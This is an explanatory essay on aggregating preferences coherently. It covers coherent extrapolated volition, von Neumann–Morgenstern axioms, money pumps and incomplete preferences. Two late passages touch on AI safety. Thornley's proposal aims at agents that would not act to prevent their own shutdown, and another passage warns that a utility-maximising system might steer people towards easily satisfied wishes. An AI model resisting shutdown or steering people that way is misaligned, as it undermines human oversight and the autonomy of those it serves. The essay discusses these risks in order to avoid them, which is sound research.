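# Making aggregated preferences coherent: standards, repair methods and agents with several levels

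## What coherence means when values are aggregated

Preference aggregation combines several sets of preferences into one. Committees, families and electorates do it whenever they have to act together, and since at least 2004 some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed that a very powerful AI system should take its goals from an aggregate of what living people want. A single person with conflicting motives faces the same problem. People disagree with one another, and many also have preferences that conflict with each other, so a procedure that merely collects preferences can produce a set that cannot guide action. Writers on aggregation therefore want a "coherent" result, but they use the word in two senses, and a procedure can achieve one kind of coherence without the other.

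### Preferences, lotteries and utility

Suppose three friends, Ana, Bilal and Chloe, are planning a Saturday together. A preference ranks one option above, below or level with another. For example, Ana ranks a sunny day at the beach above a visit to the museum, and the museum above a wet day at the beach. She cannot choose the weather, so if the forecast gives a 70 per cent chance of sun, a trip to the beach is a lottery, meaning an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability.

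A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has a higher average, weighted by probability. Suppose Ana's numbers are 10 for the sunny beach, 6 for the museum and 0 for the wet beach. With a 70 per cent chance of sun, the beach trip averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is higher than the museum's 6, so she chooses the beach. If the chance of sun fell below 60 per cent, she would choose the museum. The numbers have no natural zero or unit. Doubling them all and adding ten gives 30, 22 and 10, which represent the same preferences. Comparing Ana's 10 with Bilal's 10, or adding their utilities together, therefore requires someone to decide how to put both on a common scale.

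A set of preferences has a utility function exactly when it satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). The easiest violation to picture is a cycle, which breaks transitivity. Suppose a person prefers the beach to the museum, the museum to a hike, and the hike to the beach. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the beach would need a higher utility than itself.

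### Agreement and coherence

The best-known scheme for aggregating humanity's values is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's volition from their decision. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is for box B. Extrapolation takes this correction much further by estimating what people would want if they knew more, had more time to think, were closer to the people they would like to be, and had matured together. The AI system would then act on these extrapolated wishes, provided that they converge.

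"Coherence" in the name mostly concerns that last proviso. Yudkowsky defined it as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, without strong disagreement against it. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. He also wanted coherence to be easier to block than to create, and he refused to manufacture it. If people's extrapolated wishes do not agree, the right output may be that humanity wants nothing in particular on the matter. He would allow the designers a small search, varying how far they extrapolate and trying a second order of evaluation, but if that found no coherence, the process should fail openly.

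The Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes his later remark that the AI system "should only act on the coherent parts". *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a restatement of the proposal on the explanatory website Arbital, gives an example. Nearly everyone might want not to be killed by a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, while opinions on pizza toppings vary widely. The system should prevent the deaths but not interfere with people's choice of toppings.

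The other meaning concerns how attitudes fit together, whether in one person or a group. In *What is (in)coherence?*, Alex Worsnip argues that a combination of attitudes is incoherent when it is in the nature of those attitudes that anyone who clearly saw they held them all would tend to give one up. His example is an academic planning his Saturday. The academic prefers working on his article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, because the article matters and he can write it in his pyjamas. He prefers volunteering to watching television, because choosing television over the shelter seems callous. But he prefers watching television to writing, because he is tired and nothing obliges him to write. These preferences form a cycle. He can maintain it only because each comparison draws his attention to a different consideration and he never considers all three options at once.

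We can call the first of these agreement and the second coherence. Either can occur without the other. Three friends who all share the academic's cycle agree completely but still cannot say what they want to do, and friends whose rankings are each coherent may agree on nothing.

Yudkowsky's own text mixes the two a little. His definition of agreement counts only volitions that are "unmuddled", and by muddle he means self-contradiction in one person, such as wanting a banana only for as long as one does not have it. A person's wishes therefore count in full only if they are coherent with each other. The remark about coherent parts is also about running the system on a single extrapolated human, who might develop in several directions. In that case he wanted the AI system to keep acceptable options open instead of picking a direction itself. But the 2004 paper has no method for removing a muddle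 that survives extrapolation, and only reduces the influence of the muddled wish. Two days after drafting the rules about influence, Yudkowsky demoted them to optional extras because he thought they might make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first design.

### Coherent people, incoherent group

A group's aggregated preferences can be incoherent even when each person's preferences are coherent. An old example from voting theory, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet, shows how. In this version, the three friends ignore the weather and rank their options as follows.

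| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | beach | museum | hike |
| Bilal | museum | hike | beach |
| Chloe | hike | beach | museum |

Ana, Bilal and Chloe each have a coherent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Ana and Chloe prefer the beach to the museum, Ana and Bilal prefer the museum to the hike, and Bilal and Chloe prefer the hike to the beach.

If the friends vote on two options at a time, the option that enters last wins, so whoever sets the order of voting chooses the outing. If they vote first on beach against museum, the beach wins and then loses to the hike. If they start with museum against hike, the museum wins and then loses to the beach. If they start with hike against beach, the hike wins and then loses to the museum. If Worsnip is right, the academic's cycle would tend to disappear once he saw all of it. The friends' cycle would remain,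 because none of them would find a mistake in their own ranking, however long they studied the table.

Acting only where people agree does not solve the problem. If "agree" means unanimity, a group of coherent members can never have cyclic preferences, because when everyone prefers one option to a second, and the second to a third, everyone prefers the first to the third. But the friends are not unanimous about any pair, so they would have no collective preference and no plan for Saturday. Requiring less than unanimity makes cycles possible again. With ten people and ten options, arranged in the same rotating pattern as the table, nine of the ten people hold each preference in the cycle. This does not refute Yudkowsky's measure, which also accounts for how strongly people feel, but it shows that large majorities do not guarantee coherence. Arrow's theorem extends the problem well beyond majority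 voting.

### Where repair enters

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, complained that nobody could say what coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would recommend, because nobody had written down an explicit model of it. He thought even a bad model would help, since people could improve it. His *CEV-inspired models* presents a deliberately simple model with three stages, one for each word in CEV.

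The first, for volition, collects revealed preferences, meaning the preferences that a person's choices display. An AI system adds hypothetical ones by calculating what the person would decide in situations they have never met. The second stage, extrapolation, deals with the places where those preferences break transitivity or independence. There the system consults the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have, by working out what the person would say if asked to resolve the conflict. Everyone now has a utility function, at least in principle. In the third stage, coherence, the system puts the utility functions on a common scale and adds them up. For each person, 1 stands for the best expected result the AI system could bring about by that person's lights, and 0 for the worst. If person *i* has utility function *uᵢ*, with best value *Mᵢ* and worst value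 *mᵢ*, the group's score for an option *x* is

W(x) = Σᵢ (uᵢ(x) − mᵢ) / (Mᵢ − mᵢ).

A sum of this kind cannot produce a cycle, because it gives every option a single number. Suppose Ana scores the beach 1, the museum 0.8 and the hike 0; Bilal scores the museum 1, the hike 0.3 and the beach 0; and Chloe scores the hike 1, the beach 0.5 and the museum 0. The totals are 1.5 for the beach, 1.8 for the museum and 1.3 for the hike. They go to the museum, although two of the three prefer the beach. The sum avoids the cycle by using the strength of each person's preferences, which the table of rankings doesn't include.

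Using that information has two drawbacks. One commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that people who expect this treatment have a reason to distort their utility functions. If Ana reports 0 for the museum, for example, its total drops to 1.0 and the beach wins. Another commenter imagined that Alice and Bob both like cookies, but Bob also hates whippings. Bob's scale has to include the whippings, so a cookie moves him only a little way along it, and Alice gets more cookies even though nobody will ever be whipped. Armstrong answered that one could first discard every outcome for which some alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and then set the scales, though he found this less elegant.

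The middle stage matters more for coherence, and it is the least finished. Utilities can't be summed until each person has a utility function. Armstrong's questions to the person cover transitivity and independence. He admits to setting aside the remaining obstacles, including people who refuse to choose and people who put one good absolutely before another. Even the part he covers has a gap. For people who have never thought about transitivity, the system is supposed to offer several coherent sets of preferences "derived from their revealed preferences" and let them choose. But countless coherent sets exist, most of them nothing like the person's own preferences, and the model has no rule for deciding which ones to offer.

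Different rules for resolving circular preferences can give different answers. In Arbital's example, a diner prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helpful friend could see which topping the diner picks when offered all three, find out which one they enjoy most, or work out what they would ask for if they knew their preferences were circular. These methods may not all lead to the same pizza. Arbital also notes that refusing to serve the diner until their preferences are consistent wouldn't help.

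### Aggregating people as they are

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, objected to the extrapolation itself. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), he gave the example of Fred, who wants to marry Susie. Yudkowsky's method is to look past Fred's stated reasons to what he would endorse on reflection. According to the extrapolation, an improved Fred would not want to marry Susie, so his "volition" excludes the wedding. Goertzel thought most people would be wary of a machine that treated them like this. If Fred is inconsistent, he might also grow into many different future Freds, and someone would have to choose how to average them.

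Goertzel's alternative starts from what people want and believe now. He took goals and beliefs together, because what a goal means often depends on beliefs, and he did not require any person's set to be consistent. The procedure then searches for one set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria at once: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the sets people hold, and evidence for the beliefs in it. Armstrong's model repairs each person's preferences before combining them, whereas Goertzel's search does both in one step, on the aggregate.

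Consistency thus competes with similarity. Goertzel left open whether to weight the four criteria or to look for a result that cannot improve on one without getting worse on another. Under some weightings, a slightly inconsistent set that closely resembles the population would outscore a consistent one that resembles nobody. Logical consistency is also a weaker standard than it sounds, because "I prefer the beach to the museum, the museum to the hike and the hike to the beach" is contradictory only with the added premise that preferences must be transitive. Goertzel welcomed the free parameters in his method because he thought that people could debate them openly and that Yudkowsky's proposal would have as many if anyone spelled it out. He also conceded that his method would probably preserve more of humanity's bad side. He later recast the idea as coherent blended volition, which, according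 to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, adds the approval of each person whose opinions go into the blend.

In his post, Goertzel describes experiments with a probabilistic reasoning program in which he repaired an inconsistent set of beliefs one at a time, replacing each belief with another that fitted the rest better. Sometimes he ended up very far from the original set, even though a consistent set lay close to it. He gave no figures, and the experiments concerned beliefs, not preferences, but they are a reasonable warning that a series of small, sensible corrections can add up to a large and unnecessary change.

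### What a procedure has to settle

Anyone who wants to aggregate preferences into something that can guide action must therefore settle four things. The first is a standard, since logical consistency, transitivity and the full set of von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms rule out different things. The second is a record of the preferences that shows where they fail the standard. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* uses a drawing with arrows from preferred options to less preferred ones. A missing arrow between two options means that the agent cannot compare them, which is different from finding them equally good.

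There must also be a repair rule that turns people's existing preferences into coherent ones that are still recognisably theirs. niplav's *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* addresses this problem directly, and the answer depends on how one measures the distance between the old preferences and the new.

Finally, someone has to decide which level the standard applies to. Armstrong applied it to each person's preferences before adding them up, while Goertzel applied it only to the aggregate. The example of the three friends shows that a group can fail the standard even when each member meets it. The individual may not be the lowest level either. If Ana, Bilal and Chloe were three motives in one person, and any two could outvote the third, the same table would describe one person with cyclic preferences.

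## Choosing the standard: the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The usual standard for coherent preferences is a set of four conditions from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In the 1940s, they proved that preferences over lotteries have a utility function exactly when they meet these conditions. Most methods for repairing and combining preferences are meant to produce preferences that meet them, so it matters how good the reasons for the conditions are.

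### The four axioms

The notation X ≽ Y means that an agent likes X at least as much as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≽ Y holds but Y ≽ X does not. It is indifferent between them, written X ~ Y, when both hold. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. X, Y and Z may themselves be lotteries.

| Axiom | Formal statement | In words | Someone who violates it |
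| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | The agent can compare any two options. | They don't prefer the apple or the orange, but they don't find them equally good either. |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Comparisons carry over along a chain. | They can't taste one extra lump of sugar in coffee, so they are indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but they prefer three to one. |
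| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z | A small enough chance of even the best or worst outcome does not overturn a strict preference. | They prefer two candy bars to one, but would not accept any risk of sudden death, however small, for the second bar. |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z | Mixing the same chance of a third thing into two options leaves the preference between them as it was. | They prefer $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. |

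The examples in the last column come from *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a book-length defence of the axioms. In the independence example, the second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each option. Many people have roughly this kind of preference, and the best-known cases are the Allais choices, named after the economist Maurice Allais.

### From the axioms to a utility function

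The theorem holds in both directions. It is easy to check that anyone who ranks lotteries by their average utility satisfies the axioms. The proof of the converse builds the utility function from the agent's preferences.

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, with b the best and w the worst. Independence implies that, among lotteries between b and w, the agent prefers those with a higher chance of b. Take any outcome x between the two. The agent prefers the lottery to x when the chance of b is close to 1, and prefers x when it is close to 0. Completeness and continuity then imply that the agent is indifferent at exactly one probability, and the proof defines u(x) as that probability. For Ana, b is a sunny day at the beach and w is a wet one. She is indifferent between the museum and the beach when the chance of sun is 60 per cent, so her utility for the museum is 0.6.

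Next, take a lottery that yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Independence allows us to swap each prize for the lottery between b and w that the agent likes equally well, and the agent's attitude to the whole stays the same. After all the swaps, b and w are the only prizes left, and the total chance of b is

U = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Because the agent prefers a higher chance of b, it prefers the lottery with the higher U, which is the lottery's average utility. For example, a lottery with equal chances of the museum and the sunny beach is as good to Ana as an 80 per cent chance of the sunny beach, because 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8.

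The last step treats a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery with the same final probabilities. The textbook chapter *Risk* lists this as a fifth axiom, Reduction, while the four-axiom version builds it into the definition of a lottery. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a two-stage draw violates Reduction, even if they satisfy the other four axioms.

The utility function is unique except for its unit and zero point. If another function v represents the same preferences, it must give x the same value as the lottery that yields b with probability u(x), so

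v(x) = u(x)v(b) + (1 − u(x))v(w) = [v(b) − v(w)]u(x) + v(w).

This is u multiplied by one constant and shifted by another. On every permitted scale, the museum lies 60 per cent of the way from the wet beach to the sunny one. This is the sense in which the numbers measure the strength of Ana's preferences.

### Money pumps

The usual reason given for satisfying the axioms is that people who violate them can lose money just by following their own preferences. The theorem itself does not provide a reason.

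Gustafsson gives the example of a new professor in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the better title matters more to her than $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title. The dean charges $20 for each exchange, and she pays to move from A to C, then from C to B, then from B back to A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the exchanges.

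This pump fails against someone who looks ahead. If the professor knows that the dean will make three offers, she can see that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave her with A and less money. She prefers C to that, so she makes only the first trade, paying $20 for a contract she prefers.

The dean can get money from her despite her foresight by changing his offers. He first offers to leave her alone with contract A for $20. If she refuses, he will offer B in exchange for A, and if she refuses that, C in exchange for A. She would accept the last offer, because she prefers C to A. Refusing B would therefore leave her with C, so she would accept B, which she prefers to C. This means that if she refuses to pay at the start, she will end up with B. She prefers A with $20 less to B, so she pays, even though she knew from the start that she could keep A without paying by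 refusing all three offers.

A similar trick works on someone who violates independence. Take the person from the table who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They hold a ticket with a two-in-three chance of reaching a second round, which offers an even chance of $3 million. If they reach that round, a dealer will offer them $1 million for certain instead, unless they pay a small fee now. They know they would accept the offer, which would turn their ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and they like that less. So they pay the fee to prevent the offer, even though they would be free to decline it.

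Such arguments support some of the axioms better than others. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, observes that the classic pump covers only cycles of strict preference. The coffee drinker in the table violates transitivity without having such a cycle, so the dean's method does not work on them. Gustafsson extends the argument to such people by making two of the three options slightly worse, which turns both indifferences into strict preferences and produces a cycle. But this extension relies on completeness.

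His argument for the full independence axiom relies on completeness too. The ticket example shows only that mixing in a third prize should not reverse a preference, whereas the axiom also rules out mixing that turns a preference into indifference. For continuity, he finds something that is almost a money pump, except that the dealer gives up a very small amount in return for the payment. A person who gives safety from sudden death absolute priority would pay a fixed sum to remove any risk of it, however tiny.

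### The missing theorem

Some writers on AI draw the stronger conclusion that capable AI systems will maximise expected utility. They cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is open to exploitation, and they argue that capable systems will not throw resources away.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, replied in 2023 that none of the theorems cited for this claim establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects four axioms with a utility function and does not concern trades or losses. The same is true of the related theorems of Leonard Savage and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but the losses come from betting on inconsistent probabilities, so these arguments put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem, from statistics, concerns dominated strategies, which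 are worse than some alternative in at least one respect and better in none, but it covers only agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

Some results link exploitation to utility, but they prove less than the argument needs. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) describes one from consumer theory. A record of purchases contains no money pump exactly when, for some well-behaved utility function, every purchase maximises the utility of the goods minus their cost. The result does not involve lotteries, so this utility is not expected utility. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* credits Armstrong with showing that immunity to a generalised money pump is equivalent to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms without continuity. This is closer to what the argument needs, but Armstrong assumed completeness.

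One answer to Thornley was that every theorem has premises and that a summary in plain English need not list them all. This is fair as a point about wording, but the summaries left out completeness, and Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, full independence and continuity all depend on it. Without completeness, money pumps are still an argument against cycles and against the reversals in the ticket example, but they no longer lead to expected utility.

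### Whether preferences must be complete

Completeness had doubters from the start. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern, who asked readers to accept the idea of a person with complete preferences only "for the moment". *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Savage and the economists Robert Aumann, Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler among those who denied that rationality requires completeness. People can choose between two options without having any view about which is better, so the usual defence of completeness, that people have to choose in the end, does not show that their preferences are complete.

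The philosopher Seamus Bradley imagines someone who cannot compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari. They prefer the safari with an extra $50 to the safari alone, but they don't prefer it to scuba diving. If they were indifferent between the two holidays, they would prefer the safari with $50 to scuba diving. No single utility function can represent this pattern, because scuba diving would need the same utility as both the plain safari and the safari with $50, which must have different utilities. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, finds the same pattern in choices between pistachio ice cream, mint, and mint with chocolate chips. Because such preferences are so ordinary, he takes this as a sign that representing preferences with a single utility function is inadequate.

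Gustafsson answers a different worry, that complete preferences would be too much for any mind to hold. He understands a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one compared them. A mind therefore doesn't need to store every ranking, just as a pocket calculator doesn't need to store every sum it can work out. This makes completeness feasible, but it does not show that someone who carefully compares the two holidays and still reaches no verdict has made a mistake.

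He needs a money pump for that, and the obvious one is weak. Suppose Bradley's traveller has the safari plus $50, swaps it for scuba diving, and later swaps scuba diving for the plain safari. Neither swap goes against a preference, but together they cost the traveller $50. Nothing forces the traveller to make both swaps, though, so a dealer who tried this might only exchange one holiday for another.

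The traveller can also avoid the loss by remembering what they have turned down. Thornley's rule is that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The traveller has turned down the safari with $50, so they refuse the plain safari and go diving. The rule doesn't make them act against a preference, because they had no preference between diving and the plain safari.

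The rule does not force an agent to take the worse of two remaining options if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what choices are coming. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. It prefers A to B, so the rule forbids B, even though the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, it also prefers A to C. Both remaining options are then worse than A, so an agent that knew what was coming would not have turned A down. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, developed this defence into a formal rule for choosing, and proved that agents with incomplete preferences who follow it are immune to every pump in which their own preferences compel them to take the losing steps.

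Gustafsson's reply is a more elaborate pump. With prices added, it runs as follows. The traveller has a place on the safari and cannot compare it with scuba diving, even if one of them costs $20 more. They know that they will receive up to four offers, and that accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Keep the safari and pay $10.
2. Keep the safari and pay $20.
3. Switch to scuba diving for free.
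4. Switch to scuba diving and pay $10.

Refusing all four offers would leave them with the safari at no cost. But suppose they are cautious, and avoid any step that might lead to something worse and cannot lead to anything they prefer. At the fourth offer, they might accept or refuse. Refusing the third could therefore lead to paying $10 for the diving, and cannot lead to anything they prefer to diving for free, so they would accept the third. At the second offer, the choice is between the safari for $20 and diving for free, and they might choose either. Refusing the first could therefore lead to paying $20 for the safari, and cannot lead to anything they prefer to paying $10 for it, so they accept the first offer and pay $10 for the safari they already had.

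Someone who follows Thornley's rule pays nothing. They will not pay $20 for the safari after refusing to pay $10 for it, and they will not pay for diving after refusing it for free, so they have no reason for the caution that the money pump relies on.

The two sides disagree about a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, which holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, not on options the agent has already passed up. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies the same assumption. Gustafsson defends it by pointing to sunk costs. Once the traveller has swapped the safari and $50 for diving, the $50 is gone whatever they do next, so it should not count against the plain safari. He also argues that an agent acts irrationally if it follows a plan against its present preference, and that if it changes its preferences to suit the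 plan, it concedes that something was wrong with the old ones.

These further objections are powerful when preferences are cyclic, because the professor can escape the dean only by refusing a contract she wants. They are much weaker here, because the traveller doesn't want the plain safari more than the diving, and so can keep to the plan without changing a preference or acting against one. The remaining objection appeals to sunk costs, but it is hard to see why a past offer shouldn't be allowed to settle a choice that the traveller's preferences leave open.

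Thornley also points out that the question of rationality matters less to an agent's designers. They need to know only whether the agent can make a plan and stick to it, and it plainly can. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and treat the success of such rules as evidence against Decision-Tree Separability.

Another reply is that incomplete preferences tend not to last. *Why Not Subagents* argues that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make advance commitments that complete those preferences. Thornley answered that the argument considers only a short-sighted rule, under which the agent refuses any trade that is a loss under even one of its utility functions. A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* makes a related objection to Petersen's rule, which is that the agent chooses at the start between plans it cannot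 compare and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete.

The comment seems right about a single series of choices that the agent foresees in full. But it doesn't show that the agent had a complete ranking, because on another occasion the agent might have chosen the other plan. If a procedure for aggregating preferences fills gaps in this way, the result will depend on chance or on the order of the offers. The result may be harmless, but it shouldn't be treated as something that people wanted.

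### What counts as an outcome

Whether preferences satisfy the axioms also depends on how we describe the outcomes. Take the person who prefers the beach to the museum, the museum to a hike, and the hike to the beach. Suppose we describe each outing by what the person turned down as well as by what they did. There are now six outcomes, including "the beach instead of the museum" and "the beach instead of the hike". Each of the three preferences compares a different pair of outcomes, so there is no longer a cycle. A utility function that gives 1 to the preferred outcome in each pair and 0 to the other fits all three preferences.

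If outcomes are whole histories of the world, the same trick works for any behaviour. A utility function can assign 1 to every history in which the agent does what it actually does, and 0 to all the others. The professor who paid the dean $60 maximises this function. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, even an "agent" that does nothing counts as maximising some utility. When outcomes are described this finely, the axioms rule out no behaviour, so a repair procedure has nothing to repair.

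Descriptions can also be too coarse. Gustafsson discusses a person who prefers staying at home over going to Rome, going to Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. These preferences form a cycle if staying at home is a single outcome. But the person may feel that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, though not when it is Rome. Then "at home" covers two different outcomes, and the preferences are coherent. An algorithm that treated the two outcomes as one would remove a preference that made sense.

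Gustafsson counts two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires people to be indifferent between them. People may reasonably care about cowardice, so a difference in cowardice makes two outcomes distinct. He thinks they can't reasonably care about the bare fact that they could have kept A for free, so the professor can't excuse her $20 payment by redescribing it. This rule stops the axioms from becoming empty. But the designer of an aggregation procedure has to judge which differences are reasonable to care about before searching for violations, because a record of people's choices doesn't contain that judgement. A different judgement can turn one person's cycle into a coherent ranking.

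### Weaker standards

Preferences still have plenty of structure without completeness. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau drops completeness from a system of axioms closely related to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The preferences then correspond to a convex set of expected utilities instead of a single one, where convex means that any weighted average of two members is also in the set. Roughly, the agent prefers one option to another when every member ranks it higher. For Bradley's traveller, one member might place the safari $200 above the diving and another $200 below it. Adding $50 to the safari changes these differences to $250 above and $150 below. The two members still rank the options differently, so the traveller still has no preference.

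A repair procedure that aims at this standard must remove cycles, but it can leave gaps where a person has no view, so it has to invent fewer preferences. The drawback is that the result may not single out one option when somebody has to act. Bradley advises choosing any option that no other available option beats. If the traveller can have either holiday, with or without $50, this rule allows either holiday with the money but doesn't settle which one to take. A procedure that adds up utilities, like Armstrong's, would likewise produce a range of totals for each option.

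The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps completeness and transitivity but weakens independence. In expected utility, an improvement counts in proportion to its probability. Buchak allows each person a risk function r that adjusts this weight. For a lottery that yields a better outcome y with probability p and a worse outcome x otherwise, the risk-weighted utility is

u(x) + r(p)[u(y) − u(x)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p². With this function, Ana would treat a 70 per cent chance of sun as 49 per cent. Using her original utilities of 10, 6 and 0, the beach trip would be worth 4.9 and the museum 6, so she would go to the museum, whereas under ordinary expected utility she would go to the beach.

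Buchak's standard counts the Allais choices as coherent, so a procedure that adopted it would not change them. But pumps like the one with the ticket still work against agents who violate independence in this way, and do not rely on completeness. These agents have complete preferences, so remembering past offers is not enough to protect them. They would have to refuse a trade that they prefer at the time. A procedure that used Buchak's standard would also have to learn everyone's risk function and decide how cautious the group should be.

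The theory of Bolker and Jeffrey changes the objects of preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with stated probabilities, but for most real decisions nobody states them. In this theory people have preferences between propositions, such as "Ana goes to the beach on Saturday", and the theory derives both their probabilities and their utilities from those preferences. The utility of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true:

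V(beach) = P(sun | beach)V(beach and sun) + P(rain | beach)V(beach and rain).

This suits a group whose members disagree about the weather as well as about what they enjoy. The theory still requires completeness and transitivity. Unless utilities are unbounded both above and below, the same preferences fit several combinations of probabilities and utilities, which differ by more than the unit and the zero point. Ana's preferences would no longer fix the museum's utility at 60 per cent of the way from the wet beach to the sunny one, which would make her utilities harder to add to anyone else's.

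### The case against expected utility as a norm

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that an agent's preferences as a whole need to satisfy the axioms. They report that many decision theorists require only that preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that someone could fill in the missing comparisons without creating a conflict. Bradley's traveller meets this requirement, but the professor does not.

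They also argue that maximising expected utility is often too hard to compute, citing the economist Modibo Camara. He found that agents can make choices that satisfy the axioms in a reasonable time only if their utility functions belong to certain simple classes. For many other functions, an agent must either violate the axioms to approximate the best choice, or satisfy them and give up even on coming close to what it wanted. This is no obstacle for three friends choosing among three outings, but in a large problem, insisting on perfect coherence can damage people's aims more than the incoherence did.

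Another of their objections is that the completeness axiom can make the procedure unfaithful to people by requiring it to supply opinions they lack. Someone deciding whether to emigrate may have no settled view on how to weigh political freedom against material security. An AI system that maximises a utility function on their behalf must weigh the two anyway, and might steer them towards emigrating or staying before they have formed a preference.

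Incomplete preferences may also make AI systems safer. Thornley proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between possible futures in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent could still pursue goals, but it would have no preference about when people shut it down, and he argues that it would therefore not give up anything to prevent a shutdown. He and his co-authors report that the training method worked well in tests on some simple agents.

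Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that coherence should be local. Within one context, people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other, so a utility function can represent their preferences there even if no function could represent all their preferences. Giving an AI system a separate utility function for each context and adding up the results would not keep coherence local. The total would itself be a utility function over everything, and the system would gain by steering people into contexts where their wishes are easy to satisfy. Local coherence requires leaving some options from different contexts unranked.

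An aggregation procedure based on this model would require the friends' preferences about Saturday to satisfy all four axioms, because they have to settle on one outing and each of them has a view on every pair of options. It would not set a rate for trading off Saturday's outing against Ana's choice of career.

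## Recording preferences and measuring how incoherent they are

Making preferences coherent requires a record of what people prefer. The record can contain choices, answers to questions or ratings, each of which leaves something out.

### What the record contains

Choices show what people do when something is at stake. But when people have to choose, a single choice doesn't show whether they had a strong preference, found the options equally good or couldn't compare them.

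An interviewer can separate these cases by asking "is x at least as good as y?" in both directions. Bouyssou and Vincke start from this question in *Introduction to topics on preference modelling*. The two answers correspond to the arrows of a preference graph.

| Is x at least as good as y? | Is y at least as good as x? | Meaning | Preference graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | The person prefers x. | An arrow from x to y |
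| No | Yes | The person prefers y. | An arrow from y to x |
| Yes | Yes | The person is indifferent. | Arrows in both directions |
| No | No | The person can't compare them. | No arrow |

Yes-or-no answers still don't record how strong a preference is, and they don't allow "I do not know". The person might also answer differently next week, or act against the answer when it matters.

Ratings show how strong preferences are, and they take less effort to collect than pairwise comparisons, since ten options need ten ratings but 45 comparisons. However, a single number for each option can't express a cycle or a gap. If Worsnip's academic rated writing, volunteering and television out of ten, his answers would look coherent whatever numbers he gave. The absence of cycles in someone's ratings is therefore no evidence that their preferences contain none.

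### Gaps and ties in a preference graph

A cycle in a preference graph is a loop of arrows. Few of the possible graphs are coherent. For three options, niplav counts 512 graphs, including those with arrows from an option to itself, and only six of them represent complete rankings without ties.

Gaps, where someone can't compare two options, need different treatment from ties, where they are indifferent between them. Bradley's traveller can't compare scuba diving with the safari, with or without the extra $50, and so has a preference graph with gaps but no cycle. If each gap is recorded as indifference, the record will show a violation of transitivity that the traveller never committed, and a repair procedure would then change the record to remove it.

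The opposite mistake is to record a tie as a gap, which discards a judgement. A repair procedure can then rank one holiday far above another, even though the traveller compared them and found them equally good.

Real data also have gaps where nobody asked the question. The record should mark these separately, since asking might fill them. Choices can also make ties hard to identify. If a person picks the museum over a hike one week and the hike the next, the record has arrows in both directions, as it would for a tie, but the person may have changed their mind, made a mistake or been unable to compare the two.

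### Preferences and mistakes

A cycle in a record of choices could come from cyclic preferences, or from coherent preferences and a mistake. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which.

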